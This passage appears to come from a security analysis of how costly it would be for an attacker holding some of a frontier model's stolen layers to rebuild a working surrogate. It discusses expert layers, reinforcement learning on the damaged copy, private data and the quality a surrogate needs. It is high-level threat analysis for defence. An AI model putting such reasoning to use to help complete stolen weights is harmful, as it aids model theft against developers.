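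Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. This lowers the computation per token but could increase the number of tokens an attacker needs. If a layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight, each expert processes an average of one token in 16. Training a replacement layer of the same design would then take about 16 times as much text to give each expert as many tokens as an ordinary feed-forward block would get. An attacker could use fewer experts, but the smaller layer might not hold as much knowledge.

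Post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text, could raise or lower the recovery cost. Repairing a model's general fluency may not restore skills it gained from expensive reinforcement learning, as the weak mathematics scores of shortened models suggest. But an attacker can run reinforcement learning on a damaged surrogate without querying the victim if a program can check the answers. The surrogate would need to solve some of the problems already, and one with most of the victim's layers might well do so. None of the layer-removal studies described here tested this.

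Private training data would make it harder to recover any knowledge the attacker could not learn from public text. Some of that knowledge will be in the layers the attacker has, and some will appear in the victim model's answers. More computation would not help recover the rest.

The quality the attacker needs may matter most. Public models keep improving, so a surrogate of a frontier model is worth having only if it beats the best free one. That could require recovering nearly all of the victim's performance, and the estimates from *Small LLMs* suggest that the weights the attacker already has save the smallest share of the cost at that level.
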